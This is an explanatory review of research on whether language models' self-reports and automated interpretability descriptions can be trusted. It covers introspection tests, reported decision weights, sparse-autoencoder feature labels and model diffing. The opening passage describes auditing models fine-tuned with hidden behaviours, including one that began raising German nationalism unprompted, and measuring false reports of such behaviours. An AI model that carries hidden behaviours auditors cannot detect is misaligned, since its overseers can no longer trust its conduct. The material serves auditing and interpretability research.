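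The researchers collected five replies to each of 100 prompts and counted a prompt as a hit if at least one reply described the right behaviour. The average hit rate was 66%, compared with 39% for an earlier adapter designed to work on many models. This measure is generous, because if each reply had an independent 20% chance of being correct, 67% of prompts would still count as hits. Of all the replies, 29% described a distinctive behaviour that the model did not have, down from 59% with the earlier adapter. An auditor who doesn't know the hidden behaviour would have to separate the true reports from these false ones.

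Because the adapter is built from the model's training data, its reports might only summarise that data. Kutsyk and Zieliński tested this with the French-switching model by making a new adapter at each of five training stages. The hit rate was at most 8% at the two stages before the model had properly learned the behaviour, and above 50% at the later stages. The dataset was the same throughout, so this is good evidence, for one behaviour, that the reports depended on what the model had learned.

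The choice of comparison examples still mattered. One model, trained to answer number questions with the former German names of cities, began to bring up German nationalism unprompted. Its activity on ordinary prompts already contained a trace of this tendency, so subtracting that activity removed part of what the researchers were looking for. They had to subtract the model's activity from before the training instead.

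### Could the input alone give the answer?

In some experiments, a model predicts its internal states instead of its behaviour. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a test of introspection should require *privileged access*, meaning that nobody could get the right answer from the input alone. In their view, the experiments by Binder and colleagues meet this condition, because a second model with the same prompt did worse, but several later experiments do not.

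In one of these, Ji-An and colleagues (2025) showed Llama 3.1 8B sentences about ethical and unethical actions. Each sentence had one of two labels, which the researchers had calculated from the model's internal activity while it read the sentence. Llama then labelled new sentences with accuracy well above chance. It may have done this by monitoring its own activity, but the labels were related to whether the action was ethical, so it could also have worked them out from the meaning of the sentences.

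Singh and colleagues removed this clue by shuffling the ethical labels before calculating the internal ones. The new labels still came from the model's activity, but no longer matched the meaning of the sentences. Llama's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always giving the most common label. This shows that the original result did not require introspection, but the model may still have had access to its activity, since an arbitrary pattern may be hard to learn from examples even with such access.

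In a second experiment, models predicted whether their own knowledge or a false statement in the prompt had more influence inside the network. Singh and colleagues also trained simple classifiers given only two names from each example, such as "France" and "Rome". In predicting the influence of the model's own knowledge, which fell into three classes, the better classifier was right 50% of the time, compared with 46% for Llama 3 70B. In the Gemma 3 27B test, the classifier was right 57% of the time and the model 48%. The names alone were therefore enough to match the models' performance, whether or not the models used them in the same way.

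Singh and colleagues also re-examined a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which Claude models sometimes detected when someone had altered their internal activity to insert a concept. That test included only altered and normal trials, so "my activity has been altered" and "something is unusual" were true on exactly the same trials. They added a discriminating example, in which they used a prompt to tell the model it was obsessed with a concept but left its internal activity alone.

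Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B could tell altered trials from normal ones, but they also reported an alteration on many of the new trials. Offering "prompt manipulation" as a third answer did not fix this. With one wording of the question, Llama classified 40% of the altered trials correctly and attributed 38% to the prompt. Both are open models. The researchers could not test the Claude models from the original experiment, which might have passed.

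## Do the reasons a model gives depend on the options it was offered?

Another kind of self-report gives a reason, such as "I picked this flat because it is quieter." A single choice can't show whether the reason is right, because the flat might also be larger or cheaper. Researchers therefore offer the model many pairs of options, estimate from its choices how much each attribute counts, and compare that estimate with the model's own account. Both can depend on which options the researchers offered. Nobody seems to have changed the range of the options and then asked a model again how much each attribute counts, so most of the evidence here is indirect.

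### Estimating decision weights

Suppose a model chooses between flats A and B, which differ in size and noise. The usual method, logistic regression, assumes that each difference adds to or subtracts from the log-odds of choosing A:

log-odds of A = *w*₁ × (extra size of A) − *w*₂ × (extra noise of A)

Log-odds of zero mean an even chance, and positive values mean the model is more likely to choose A. The researcher looks for the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ that make the model's actual choices most probable. Suppose they are 0.02 per square metre and 0.05 per decibel. If A is 20 square metres larger but 10 decibels noisier, the log-odds are 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so the model should choose A about 48% of the time.

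This only works if size and noise vary separately. Suppose that in every pair, each extra 10 square metres comes with 2 decibels less noise. The log-odds then rise by 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 for every 10 square metres. A model that ignored noise and gave size a weight of 0.03 would make the same choices. "I care about size and quiet" and "I care only about size" would both fit these choices until the researcher added an example that distinguished them, such as a pair with a large, noisy flat.

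### Why "which matters most?" needs a range

Even when the weights are known exactly, they don't settle which attribute matters most. That also depends on how much the options differ.

| Largest differences on offer | Effect of size | Effect of noise | Larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 square metres, 10 decibels | 0.4 | 0.5 | Noise |
| 100 square metres, 10 decibels | 2.0 | 0.5 | Size |

The model has the same weights in both rows. "Noise matters most to me" is true for the first set of flats and false for the second, and without a range it is neither true nor false. Comparing the raw weights doesn't help, because they depend on the units. If the researcher measured size in tens of square metres, its weight would be 0.2 instead of 0.02. The exchange rate between noise and size is the same for both sets, with one decibel less noise worth 2.5 square metres.

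Decision researchers have long known about this problem in people. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, tested the principle that when an attribute's weight refers to the whole range on offer, the weight should grow with that range. Baron (2000), in *Measuring value tradeoffs*, describes one of the tasks, in which people compared the importance of a $10,000 difference in salary with that of the difference between either 10 and 20 days of holiday or 5 and 25 days. Doubling the holiday range did not increase its judged importance.

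How much people adjust their weights to the ranges on offer depends heavily on how the researcher asks. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, reports Fischer's results on an index where 1 means full adjustment and 0 means none. Asking people directly about importance gave 0.12. Asking them to compare the two ranges, such as whether 20 more days of holiday are worth a fifth of the $10,000, gave 0.62. Asking them to find changes of equal value gave 0.63 to 0.78. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, also found that people adjusted too little, but the shortfall was smaller with a regression procedure than with direct judgements.

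Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt's experiments in *Are importance weights sensitive to the range of alternatives* suggest that people have a plausible range in mind when they say how much weight they give something, and are unwilling to change it because the options in front of them have changed. Someone who says salary matters more than holidays may be talking about jobs in general rather than the ones on offer.

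The answer causes problems when somebody applies it to a narrower set of options. In Monat's example, a buyer gives price 70% of the weight and chooses among three cars that cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. If the buyer rescales each attribute so that the worst car scores 0 and the best scores 10, a $200 difference covers the whole price scale. The cheapest car wins with 7.0 points to the runner-up's 4.1, although it is no better than either rival on anything else.

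### The chooser may change too

The flat example assumed that the weights stay fixed when the options change, but they don't always. Baron cites an experiment in which most people would drive 20 minutes to save $5 on a $15 calculator, but few would do so to save $5 on a $125 jacket. Studies have had conflicting results on whether the range alone changes people's trade-offs. Wittink, Krishnamurthi and Reibstein (1990) found in *The Effect of Differences in the Number of Attribute Levels* that adding intermediate levels to an attribute can raise its estimated importance even if its range stays the same.

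Language models' trade-offs also shift with context. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models choose between standard and premium versions of products, and varied whether the prompt framed the purchase as a treat or a practical need. Every model chose premium more often when the purchase was framed as a treat. But this framing made the model both less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality, as a theory of human choice predicts, in only 26% of the combinations of model and framing.

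In one experiment, Sun and colleagues varied only the mix of examples. Before a neutral test question, the prompt listed eight other shopping problems without saying what anyone had chosen. As the number framed as treats rose from none to eight, the average share of premium choices rose from 49% to 74%. This is direct evidence that how often a kind of example appears can change a model's choices. They did not ask the models for their reasons, so we don't know whether the reasons would also have changed. But a researcher who changes the options can't assume that the weights have stayed the same, and has to estimate them again.

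### Preferences that nobody could guess

A model can often give a plausible reason for choosing a condo without knowing anything about its own choices, because it knows what people usually want. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, prevented this by training GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to have random preferences. They invented 100 agents, each with its own kind of decision, such as Macbeth choosing between condos. Each agent gave five attributes random weights between −100 and +100, so it was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The models trained on 50 choices per agent and never saw the weights.

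The researchers then had each model make 50 new choices per agent and estimated its weights from those choices by regression. The estimated weights correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the training had largely worked. In separate conversations, where the models couldn't see their earlier choices, the models rated how heavily they weighted each attribute.

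| Stage | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from the original model, before any training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports after further training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The numbers are correlations between the reported weights and those estimated from the trained model's choices. For the last row, the researchers trained the models on the correct weights of half the agents and tested them on the other half. That training also raised the correlation for 100 new agents, whose preferences the researchers had not set, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. Those gains are harder to interpret because the models were choosing as they thought each character would, and they could have used common sense for both the choices and the reports.

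The low correlations in the first row rule out common sense as the main source of the reports about random preferences, but they don't show that the model observes its own decision as it happens. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that training on choices might also have given the models a tendency to report the right weights, and Singh and colleagues note that the reports could come from stored self-knowledge.

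### Which range did the reports refer to?

Before running the regression, Plunkett and colleagues divided each difference by the attribute's full range, so an estimated weight describes the effect of going from the lowest value to the highest. The prompts never gave that range. The prompt asking a model for its weights included only one pair, such as two central vacuum systems with noise levels of 68 and 65 decibels and filtration efficiencies of 97% and 95%. Whether two percentage points of filtration is a large difference depends on how much other systems vary. Unless the model had learned this from the training choices, it had to guess.

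A wrong guess about what the researchers meant by a weight would probably have made the models' reports look worse than they were. It could not easily have produced the correlations, since the random weights were unrelated to the ranges. Some of the improvement from the second round of training might come from the models learning the intended meaning.

However, a correlation is a weak test of whether a model knows how important each attribute is, because it also depends on whether the model knows if the agent wants more or less of the attribute. Suppose a model always gave the right direction but the same strength for every attribute. If the true weights were spread evenly from −100 to +100, its reports would still have a correlation of 0.87 with them. If it got the direction right only 81% of the time, the correlation would be 0.54. Changing the range affects the strengths but not the directions,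 so these correlations could be high even if the models knew little about the strengths.

A replication shows that the accuracy of reports can change a lot while the options stay the same. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained open models on 100 such characters, with attribute values drawn uniformly from fixed ranges that the prompts again left out. They tested the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 at two points in its training. From the first to the second, the correlation between its choices and the intended weights rose only from 0.82 to 0.92, while the correlation between its reports and its choices rose from 0.25 to 0.83. The ranges were the same at both points, so a misunderstanding about them can't easily explain the poor earlier reports.

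The 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions learned to choose well, but their reports ended up negatively correlated with their choices, which Atkinson and colleagues could not explain. They also tested whether reporting and choosing relied on the same parts of the adapter that held the new preferences. On a similarity scale where 1 means an identical pattern, models that reported accurately averaged 0.34 and those that didn't averaged 0.08. The two groups overlapped, so a model's score doesn't show whether its reports are accurate, but the difference in averages suggests that accurate reports tend to draw on the same information as the choices.

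### Naming the attribute that mattered most

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) studied preferences that models already had. The options were drugs, public policies or pieces of software, each described by four attributes. A drug, for example, was rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. The model gave its choice and the most important attribute for that choice in a single line. The study tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with and without extended reasoning.

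Freedman and Toni fitted a logistic regression to each model's answers on 400 problems and applied it to 100 new ones to find the attribute that drove each choice. They coded the levels as −1, 0 and 1, so the difference between two options on an attribute runs from −2 to 2. Multiplying this difference by the attribute's weight gives its contribution to the choice. The *driver* is the attribute that contributes most to the option the regression predicts. This avoids part of the range problem, because the driver is calculated separately for each pair from the actual differences in that pair.

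The regression predicted 80.4% of the models' choices, compared with 69.2% for a rule that weights all attributes equally. But the models named the driver only 61.0% of the time. Agreement was 69.7% for decisions about policies, 57.4% for drugs and 55.9% for software. Extended reasoning raised agreement for the GPT and Qwen models in all three kinds of decision and lowered it for Ministral. When the same model scored how decisive each difference was in a separate conversation, overall agreement was about the same, at 61.3%.

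### How the choice of pairs shaped these figures

Freedman and Toni kept only pairs in which each option was better on at least one attribute. This makes sense, since choosing a drug that is better in some respects and worse in none is little evidence of a model's priorities. But leaving out the other pairs affects both headline figures. If every level is equally likely, 37.5% of randomly drawn pairs of different options have a clear winner. If the test had included these pairs and the models had always chosen the winner, agreement on choices would have been about 88% instead of 80.4%.

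The restriction also limits which reasons are plausible. In 24% of the remaining pairs, each option is better on exactly one attribute, so a model can name the right attribute from the table alone. If a model named at random any attribute on which its chosen option is better, it would match the driver roughly 60% to 70% of the time when the regression predicts the choice correctly, depending on the weights. It would never match when the prediction is wrong, because the driver then favours the other option. Overall, it would match about half the time, so 61% is only modest evidence that the models can identify their own priorities.

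Some of the disagreement comes from cases where the two largest contributions were similar. Freedman and Toni ranked cases by the gap between these contributions, this time using the option the model actually chose. The named attribute differed from the driver in 42% of the quarter with the smallest gaps, but in only 11% of the quarter with the largest. The 11% figure may overstate how accurately the model reports its reasons, because we would also expect a large gap when the chosen option has just one advantage and there is nothing else to name.

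Selecting pairs this way also makes the differences between options slightly correlated across attributes, because an option that is ahead on three attributes has to be behind on the fourth. If all levels are equally likely, the correlation between any two differences is about −0.19. Regression can handle a correlation this weak if its assumptions about the choices are right.

### Could the regression have picked the wrong driver?

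The mismatch might come from the regression rather than the model. To check, Freedman and Toni made the regression more flexible in two ways. One version let a two-step difference count for more or less than twice a one-step difference, and the other estimated each combination of differences separately. Agreement with the named attribute hardly changed, at 60.9% for the first version and 60.5% for the second.

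All three versions still use only the difference between the options. Suppose a model rejects any drug with low safety but treats medium and high safety the same. The difference between low and medium would then decide its choice, while the difference between medium and high would have no effect, but all three versions count each as one step. The model could correctly name safety as its reason while the regression gave a different one. A version with a separate effect for each level would test for this.

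Freedman and Toni also ran a more convincing check that didn't rely on the regression's form. In three combinations of model and theme, they took the 314 cases where the attribute the model named differed from the driver, and changed the options to see which of the two mattered more.

| Change to the options | Choice changed when applied to the driver | Choice changed when applied to the named attribute |
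|---|---|---|
| Remove the attribute | 59.2% | 36.0% |
| Set it to medium for both options | 59.6% | 30.6% |

In these cases the regression usually identified the more influential attribute, so the method alone doesn't explain the mismatch. But the attribute the model named often mattered too, and a model that has to give one reason can't name both.

The researchers also replaced the drugs' durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging. Models named that attribute in no more than 0.3% of cases. This shows that they don't name attributes at random, but knowing what drugs are for would be enough to produce the same result.

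Setting an attribute to medium for both options reduces its range to zero, so this is the closest existing test of whether stated reasons depend on the options. In another task, about hospital cybersecurity and with six attributes, this change altered the choice in 9% to 24% of cases and the attribute named as the reason in 17% to 43%, depending on the model and the attribute. However, the named attribute often varied even without this change. When two versions of the same hospital problem differed at most in the order of the options and attributes, the answers named different attributes 38% of the time.

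### Changing the options without changing the chooser

The two main designs have different strengths, but neither tests what happens to reported weights when the range or the correlations change.

| | Plunkett and colleagues | Freedman and Toni |
|---|---|---|
| Could common sense supply the answer? | No, for the random preferences | Yes |
| Could the model see its choice when giving the reason? | No | Yes |
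| What does "important" refer to? | The attribute's full range | One pair of options |
| Did the model know the range? | Only from training examples | It knew the three levels, which had no units |
| Did the range change? | No | Only to zero, for one attribute at a time |
| Did the correlations between attributes change? | No | No |

A model trained on random preferences would suit the missing test, because the researcher knows roughly what its weights should be. The researcher could offer the model flats that differ by up to 20 square metres in one condition and up to 100 in the other, with the same 10-decibel range of noise in both, and state these ranges in the prompt. The model's choices in each condition would show whether its weights were still 0.02 for size and 0.05 for noise. If they were, the reported importance of size relative to noise should rise from 0.8 to 4.

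The researcher should also ask how many square metres one decibel is worth, since the answer should be 2.5 in both conditions. A model that gets this right but doesn't change its importance ratings is probably using "important" in a general sense, as people seem to. If it gets both wrong, it may be unable to report its own trade-offs accurately. An overall correlation could easily hide the problem. If the researcher doubled the range of one attribute in five and the model's reports stayed the same, they could still have a correlation of about 0.95 with the correct weights.

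To test whether correlations between attributes affect the reasons a model gives, the researcher would show the same model one set of pairs in which larger flats are always quieter and another in which size and noise vary separately. Each time, the researcher would ask how much weight the model gives each attribute. Both sets should end with the same few test pairs, which include large, noisy flats. If the model's choices on those pairs stay the same but its stated reason moves from noise to size, the reason depends on the mix of options, not on a change in the model's preferences.

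## Do descriptions of a network's internal features depend on the text sampled?

A person or another model has to describe each part of a model's network from examples of text that make it active, because a part can't answer questions about itself. A whole model can answer questions about its own choices, whether or not those answers are right. Relying on examples makes their effect easier to study, because researchers can change the text without changing the network and repeat the procedure for hundreds of parts.

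### From text to description

When a language model reads a passage, each neuron produces a number, called its *activation*, for every token (a word or piece of a word). Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. To get units that are easier to describe, researchers train a *sparse autoencoder*, a small extra network that converts the model's activity into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero at any moment. Each entry in the list is a *feature*. One autoencoder that Paulo and colleagues studied, for Google's Gemma 2 9B model, has about 131,000 features, with fewer than 60 active at a time.

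To describe these features automatically, they ran 10 million tokens of web text through the model and, for each feature, selected 40 short passages that activated it. A second language model, the *explainer*, received these passages with the active tokens marked and described the pattern. Another model, the *scorer*, used the description to predict where the feature would be active in other passages.

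Researchers use several scores, which differ mainly in what the scorer has to do.

| Score | How it works |
|---|---|
| Simulation | The scorer predicts how strongly the feature is active, and the score is the correlation with its real activations |
| Detection | The scorer says whether a passage activates the feature |
| Fuzzing | The scorer says whether the marked words in a passage are the ones that activate the feature |
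| Embedding | A small model measures how closely each passage matches the description |
| Purity | The scorer rates how clearly each passage expresses the described concept, and the score is high if those passages have the strongest activations |

A simulation score of 0 is no better than chance. For detection, fuzzing and embedding, chance is 0.5.

The choice of text affects which features can be described at all, because a feature that is never active on the text can't get a description. In the autoencoder with 131,000 features, 15% never became active on the 10 million tokens of web text. With text from the Pile, a large mixed collection that more closely resembles the autoencoder's training data, 1% stayed inactive.

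### Three corpora, three meanings

The first clear case of a description that changed with the text came from BERT, an older language model from Google. Bolukbasi and colleagues ran several corpora (collections of text) through it and read the ten sentences in each that activated a given neuron most strongly. For neuron 221, the top sentences in a corpus of questions from the website Quora were about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with a date and described events such as an air battle in 1940. In novels, they described characters taking out objects such as a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Someone who saw only one of these corpora could have confidently written a description that did not fit the other two.

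Neuron 221 was not unusual, as the researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four corpora. Two annotators both saw a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences, compared with 14% of sets of ten random sentences, so the researchers didn't simply imagine the patterns. But the annotators also both saw a pattern in 82% of the sets of top sentences for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons that we have no reason to think mean anything. A clear pattern in a neuron's top sentences is therefore weak evidence that the neuron tracks that pattern.

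The paper gives two main reasons. BERT represents similar sentences in similar ways, so the sentences at the far end of any direction are often close neighbours that share a topic or style. Each corpus also occupies its own region of BERT's internal space, so the neighbours at the far end differ between corpora. Someone trying to learn what "north" means by visiting the ten northernmost houses in several cities would have a similar problem. The houses in each city might share a feature, such as a view of the harbour, that comes from their neighbourhood and doesn't explain what "north" means.

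This is why the paper separates global concepts from dataset-level ones, which a direction tracks only within one corpus. To measure how common each kind was, the researchers sorted the sentences in each corpus into five groups by activation and checked whether each of 915 common words became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. Within a single corpus, this was true of 23% to 30% of word-neuron pairs, compared with 1.7% by chance. It was true in all four corpora for only 1.9% of pairs. That is still far more than chance would produce across all four, so BERT has some global directions, but most of the relationships found in one corpus did not hold in all of them.

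This experiment swapped whole corpora rather than mixing them in different proportions. It shows that different kinds of text can lead to different descriptions, but it is only indirect evidence about the effect of frequency.

### The strongest passages or a wider sample?

Bolukbasi and colleagues looked only at the sentences with the strongest activations. According to *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026), language models still usually write descriptions from such examples. These examples are rare by definition, so a description based on them may miss most of what activates a feature.

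Paulo and colleagues compared three ways of choosing passages for the explainer: the passages that activated the feature most strongly, a random sample of all passages that activated it, and equal numbers from each tenth of those passages when ranked by activation strength (*quantile sampling*). They then scored every description on 100 passages that activated the feature, ten from each tenth, and 100 that did not. The table gives median scores across more than 500 features.

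| Passages shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Equal numbers from each tenth | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Strongest only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| None (a random description) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

This is direct evidence that the mix of discovery examples affects a description, since only the share of strong and weak activations changed, while the network and corpus stayed the same. But the average effect is small, and its direction depends on the score. Strongly activating passages gave the worst results on fuzzing and detection but the best on embedding. Random and quantile sampling gave almost the same results, as expected, because each tenth contains the same number of passages. Drawing equally from all ten therefore produces about the same mix as a random sample, with less random variation.

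The effect on individual features can be much larger. For one feature, the explainer used the strongest passages to produce a description of buffers as things that separate or protect. The wider sample also included "buff" and the television character Buffy, and the resulting description raised the detection score from 0.74 to 0.93. For another feature, the strongest passages were clearly about food, and the description scored 0.89. From the wider sample, the explainer produced a vague description about words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54, barely better than chance. A wider sample can reveal a second meaning, but it can also obscure the main one by adding weak activations that have little in common.

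Descriptions based on the strongest passages were generally better at rejecting inactive passages but missed more of the weakly active ones. Scoring them only on strong activations would have hidden this weakness, just as new strings with "lizard" in front hide the error in the "starts with" rule. Paulo and colleagues point out that the usual form of simulation scoring comes close to doing this, because it mixes the strongest passages with random ones to save money.

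This may be one reason high scores can mislead. OpenAI found more than 1,000 neurons in GPT-2 with descriptions that scored at least 0.8, and took this to mean that the descriptions explained most of each neuron's strongest activity. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the best-scoring 0.6% of that project's descriptions as predictions of when the neurons would activate. Only 64% of the predicted activations were real, and the descriptions missed half of the real ones.

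The labels given to neurons in image-processing networks also depend on which activations are examined. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) reports that standard methods label a neuron using only about the top 0.5% of its activations. When the researchers lowered this threshold, some kinds of label became more common and others less common. They therefore divide each neuron's activations into several ranges and label each range separately.

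### Which inactive passages should the scorer see?

Scoring a description also requires passages that don't activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues used equal numbers of active and inactive passages, although most features are active on less than 0.1% of the text. As with the chatbot that rarely gives in, a description can do well on such a balanced test even if most of the passages that match it in ordinary text don't activate the feature.

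Random inactive passages are also easy to reject. If a feature responds to "bank" only in the financial sense, the test needs passages about river banks to distinguish the description "the word bank" from "financial banks", but random passages rarely mention river banks. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds a harder set of inactive passages, on which a closely related feature is active. This also addresses the problem in *Descriptive Collision* that a description can be accurate for one feature and fit many others equally well.

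Recent studies increasingly use a mix of passages to write descriptions. *Massive Activations* shows the explainer up to ten of the passages that activate the feature most strongly and five from each quarter of the activation range. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses documents from several levels of activation, along with some that are inactive. Its scorer must identify which level each document came from, so a description that fits only the strongest cases won't score well.

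An explainer can also look for its own evidence. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built an agent that tests and revises its descriptions over up to ten rounds. They tried it on 100 features, starting with either stored passages from a corpus or single tokens inserted into a very short template. The first descriptions scored 82.1% with the passages and 72.7% with the tokens. After revision, the scores were 91.4% and 88.5%, so the gap shrank from 9.4 points to 2.9. Poor starting examples seem to matter less when the explainer can collect others.

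However, a description can pass their scoring test even if it leaves out an unrelated kind of text that also activates the feature. In the test, a model reads the description and writes prompts that should activate the feature, along with similar prompts that should not. If BERT's neuron 221 had the description "questions about the meaning of songs", the prompts would probably include other questions about songs and perhaps about poems, but not sentences about air battles.

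### How much do the scores change?

The most detailed study of these choices dates from July 2026. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, studied sparse autoencoder features from two models, the small research model Pythia-160M and the Swiss multilingual model Apertus-8B. They aimed for about 250 features in each experiment and changed one part of the procedure at a time:

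- **Corpus:** They took passages from the Pile, general web text, Wikipedia or computer code.
- **Random draw:** They repeated the procedure five times on the Pile, each time picking ten of a feature's 100 strongest passages at random.
- **Explainer:** Either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini wrote the description from the same passages.
- **Paraphrase:** They reworded each description three times and scored every version on the same passages.

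Gemini Flash was the scorer throughout. To measure how consistent the scores were, the researchers used the *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC), which is the share of all the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

The variance within features measures how much a single feature's score changes from one condition to another. If the variance is 0.04 between features and 0.01 within them, the ICC is 0.8, and a feature that scores well in one condition will usually score well in another. If the variance within features rises to 0.16, the ICC falls to 0.2. The estimate can be slightly negative when scores for the same feature differ as much as scores for different features. The paper treats values below 0.5 as poor and values of at least 0.75 as good.

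Each cell in the table gives the ICC for Pythia, then for Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.028 / 0.155 | 0.151 / 0.414 | 0.076 / 0.018 | 0.122 / 0.110 |
| Random draw | −0.021 / −0.049 | 0.178 / 0.071 | 0.349 / 0.162 | −0.010 / −0.078 |
| Explainer | 0.568 / 0.435 | 0.747 / 0.846 | 0.295 / 0.129 | 0.480 / 0.289 |
| Paraphrase | 0.860 / 0.930 | 0.824 / 0.926 | 0.240 / 0.267 | 0.650 / 0.849 |

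For every score except fuzzing, rewording the description mattered much less than changing the text. Simulation scores on Pythia were highly consistent across paraphrases (0.860), but a feature's score on one corpus or draw barely predicted its score on another. The text sampled can therefore change which features a researcher would choose for further study. Two lists of Pythia's ten best features by simulation score shared about seven features when only the wording changed, but typically none when the draws differed, which is no better than picking features at random.

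The choice of text also affected the scores more than the autoencoder's design did, although researchers often use these scores to compare designs. For simulation on Pythia, the paper attributes at least half of the variation to the random draw of text and only a few per cent to the design.

### Reading the low figures

Some of these figures call for caution because each draw seems to have affected all the features in the same way. The average simulation score on Pythia was 0.52 in one draw and −0.12 in another. If each draw had picked passages independently for each feature, such differences should have almost averaged out across more than 200 features. The averages for Apertus also rose and fell in the same order over the five draws. One random seed may have picked passages of the same ranks for every feature, such as the third-strongest and fortieth-strongest.

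These shared shifts count as variation within features, so they lower the ICC. But a rough calculation from the published averages and spreads suggests that removing them would raise Pythia's ICC from −0.021 to only about 0.1, so the order of the features would still be unreliable.

Detection has low ICCs for a different reason. The ICC is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between features, so it can be low just because the features have similar scores. Across draws on Pythia, the standard deviation between features was only 0.05 to 0.06. Each detection score used ten active and ten inactive passages, so one changed answer moves it by 0.05. The ranking of features by detection score is therefore unreliable, even though the scores barely change.

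Scores may also differ between corpora because some features are specific to a domain. A description of a feature that responds to programming comments, for example, should do better on code than on an encyclopaedia. Van der Ben and colleagues therefore don't treat all differences between corpora as errors, but they point out that agreement was also poor between the Pile and the general web text, where specialisation is a less likely explanation. Changing the corpus also changes the passages, and new passages from the same corpus were enough to make the scores inconsistent. So the experiment can't show how much of the corpus effect comes from the kind of text and how much from chance in sampling.

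The corpus and draw experiments are indirect evidence about frequency, because neither was designed to vary how often each kind of passage appears. The draws show how much a description and its score can depend on chance when they rely on so few passages. A researcher could make the scores repeatable by always using the ten strongest passages from one fixed corpus, but the scores would still depend on those ten passages.

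### When scores and descriptions move separately

An unstable score doesn't prove that the description is unstable. The paper includes several individual features that show how the two can come apart.

| Feature | What changed | Descriptions | Simulation scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2208 | Random draw | Equations and algebra in all five draws | −0.18 to 0.73 |
| Pythia 7223 | Corpus | Germs and diseases in three corpora, computer viruses in code | 0.69 to 0.88 |
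| Apertus 63699 | Corpus | Headings; properties of objects; attributed statements; assembly language | 0.68 to 0.82 |
| Apertus 4081 | Corpus | Headings; ends of phrases; passive constructions; assembly language | 0.48 to 0.81 |

For feature 2208, the paper gives identical descriptions for three of the five draws, but their simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01. The description can't have caused these differences. Van der Ben and colleagues attribute them to the passages used for scoring, although chance variation in the scorer's answers could also have contributed.

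By contrast, feature 63699 had fairly steady scores, but its four descriptions have almost nothing in common. A researcher who checked only the scores would have concluded that the feature was well understood. The descriptions of feature 7223 also changed, but this makes sense because "viruses and infection" covers both diseases and malicious software. Several corpora together give a better description of this feature than any one of them does.

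The researchers also measured the similarity of descriptions automatically, by converting each one into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. Out of a maximum of 1, descriptions of the same feature had an average similarity of 0.89 across draws and 0.84 across corpora for Pythia, and 0.88 and 0.82 for Apertus. The researchers conclude that descriptions stay similar even when scores vary a lot. That seems right for feature 2208, but the measure also gives high scores to very different descriptions. The descriptions of feature 4081, which range from headings to assembly language, still had an average similarity of 0.81. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how similar the descriptions of two unrelated features are, which the paper's table of similarities doesn't include.

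The examples also suggest that some descriptions reflect the corpus more than the feature. The paper discusses four features in its corpus experiment. When the text sampled was computer code, three of them got descriptions about assembly language, a low-level programming language. On the Pile, two of those three got descriptions about headings or titles. These are a few selected cases, but they resemble what happened with BERT, where the extreme sentences in a corpus shared a pattern whichever direction the researchers examined. The problem did not show up in the scores, because the scoring passages came from the same code. "Assembly language" scored 0.82 for feature 63699 and 0.74 for one of the others.

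A tester would have to vary the discovery and scoring passages separately to distinguish the two kinds of instability. Scoring a single description on five sets of passages would show how much the score depends on the scoring passages. Writing five descriptions from different passages and scoring them all on one large set, drawn from several corpora, would show how much the description depends on the discovery passages. If the description "assembly language" reflected the corpus rather than the feature, its score should drop when the scoring set includes headings and ordinary prose that also activate the feature.

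## Do descriptions of how two models differ hold on other prompts?

Developers often release an updated model without knowing everything the update changed. *Diff Mining* (2026) points out that a change can be subtle and appear only in rare contexts that nobody thought to test. In *model diffing*, a tester looks for such changes by giving the old and updated models the same prompts, showing a third model some of the paired answers, and asking it to describe the difference. As with feature descriptions, the third model's description depends on the text it reads, which depends on the tester's prompts.

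### Why both models need the same prompts

Suppose a tester compares two models using records of their conversations with different customers. The models are identical, but one gets far more programming questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about programming | 80% | 20% |
| Programming answers that contain code | 90% | 90% |
| Other answers that contain code | 5% | 5% |
| All answers that contain code | 73% | 22% |

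A third model reading these answers might well describe Model A as more technical. New answers from the same records would support that description, because they would have the same mix of topics. The difference would disappear if both models answered the same questions.

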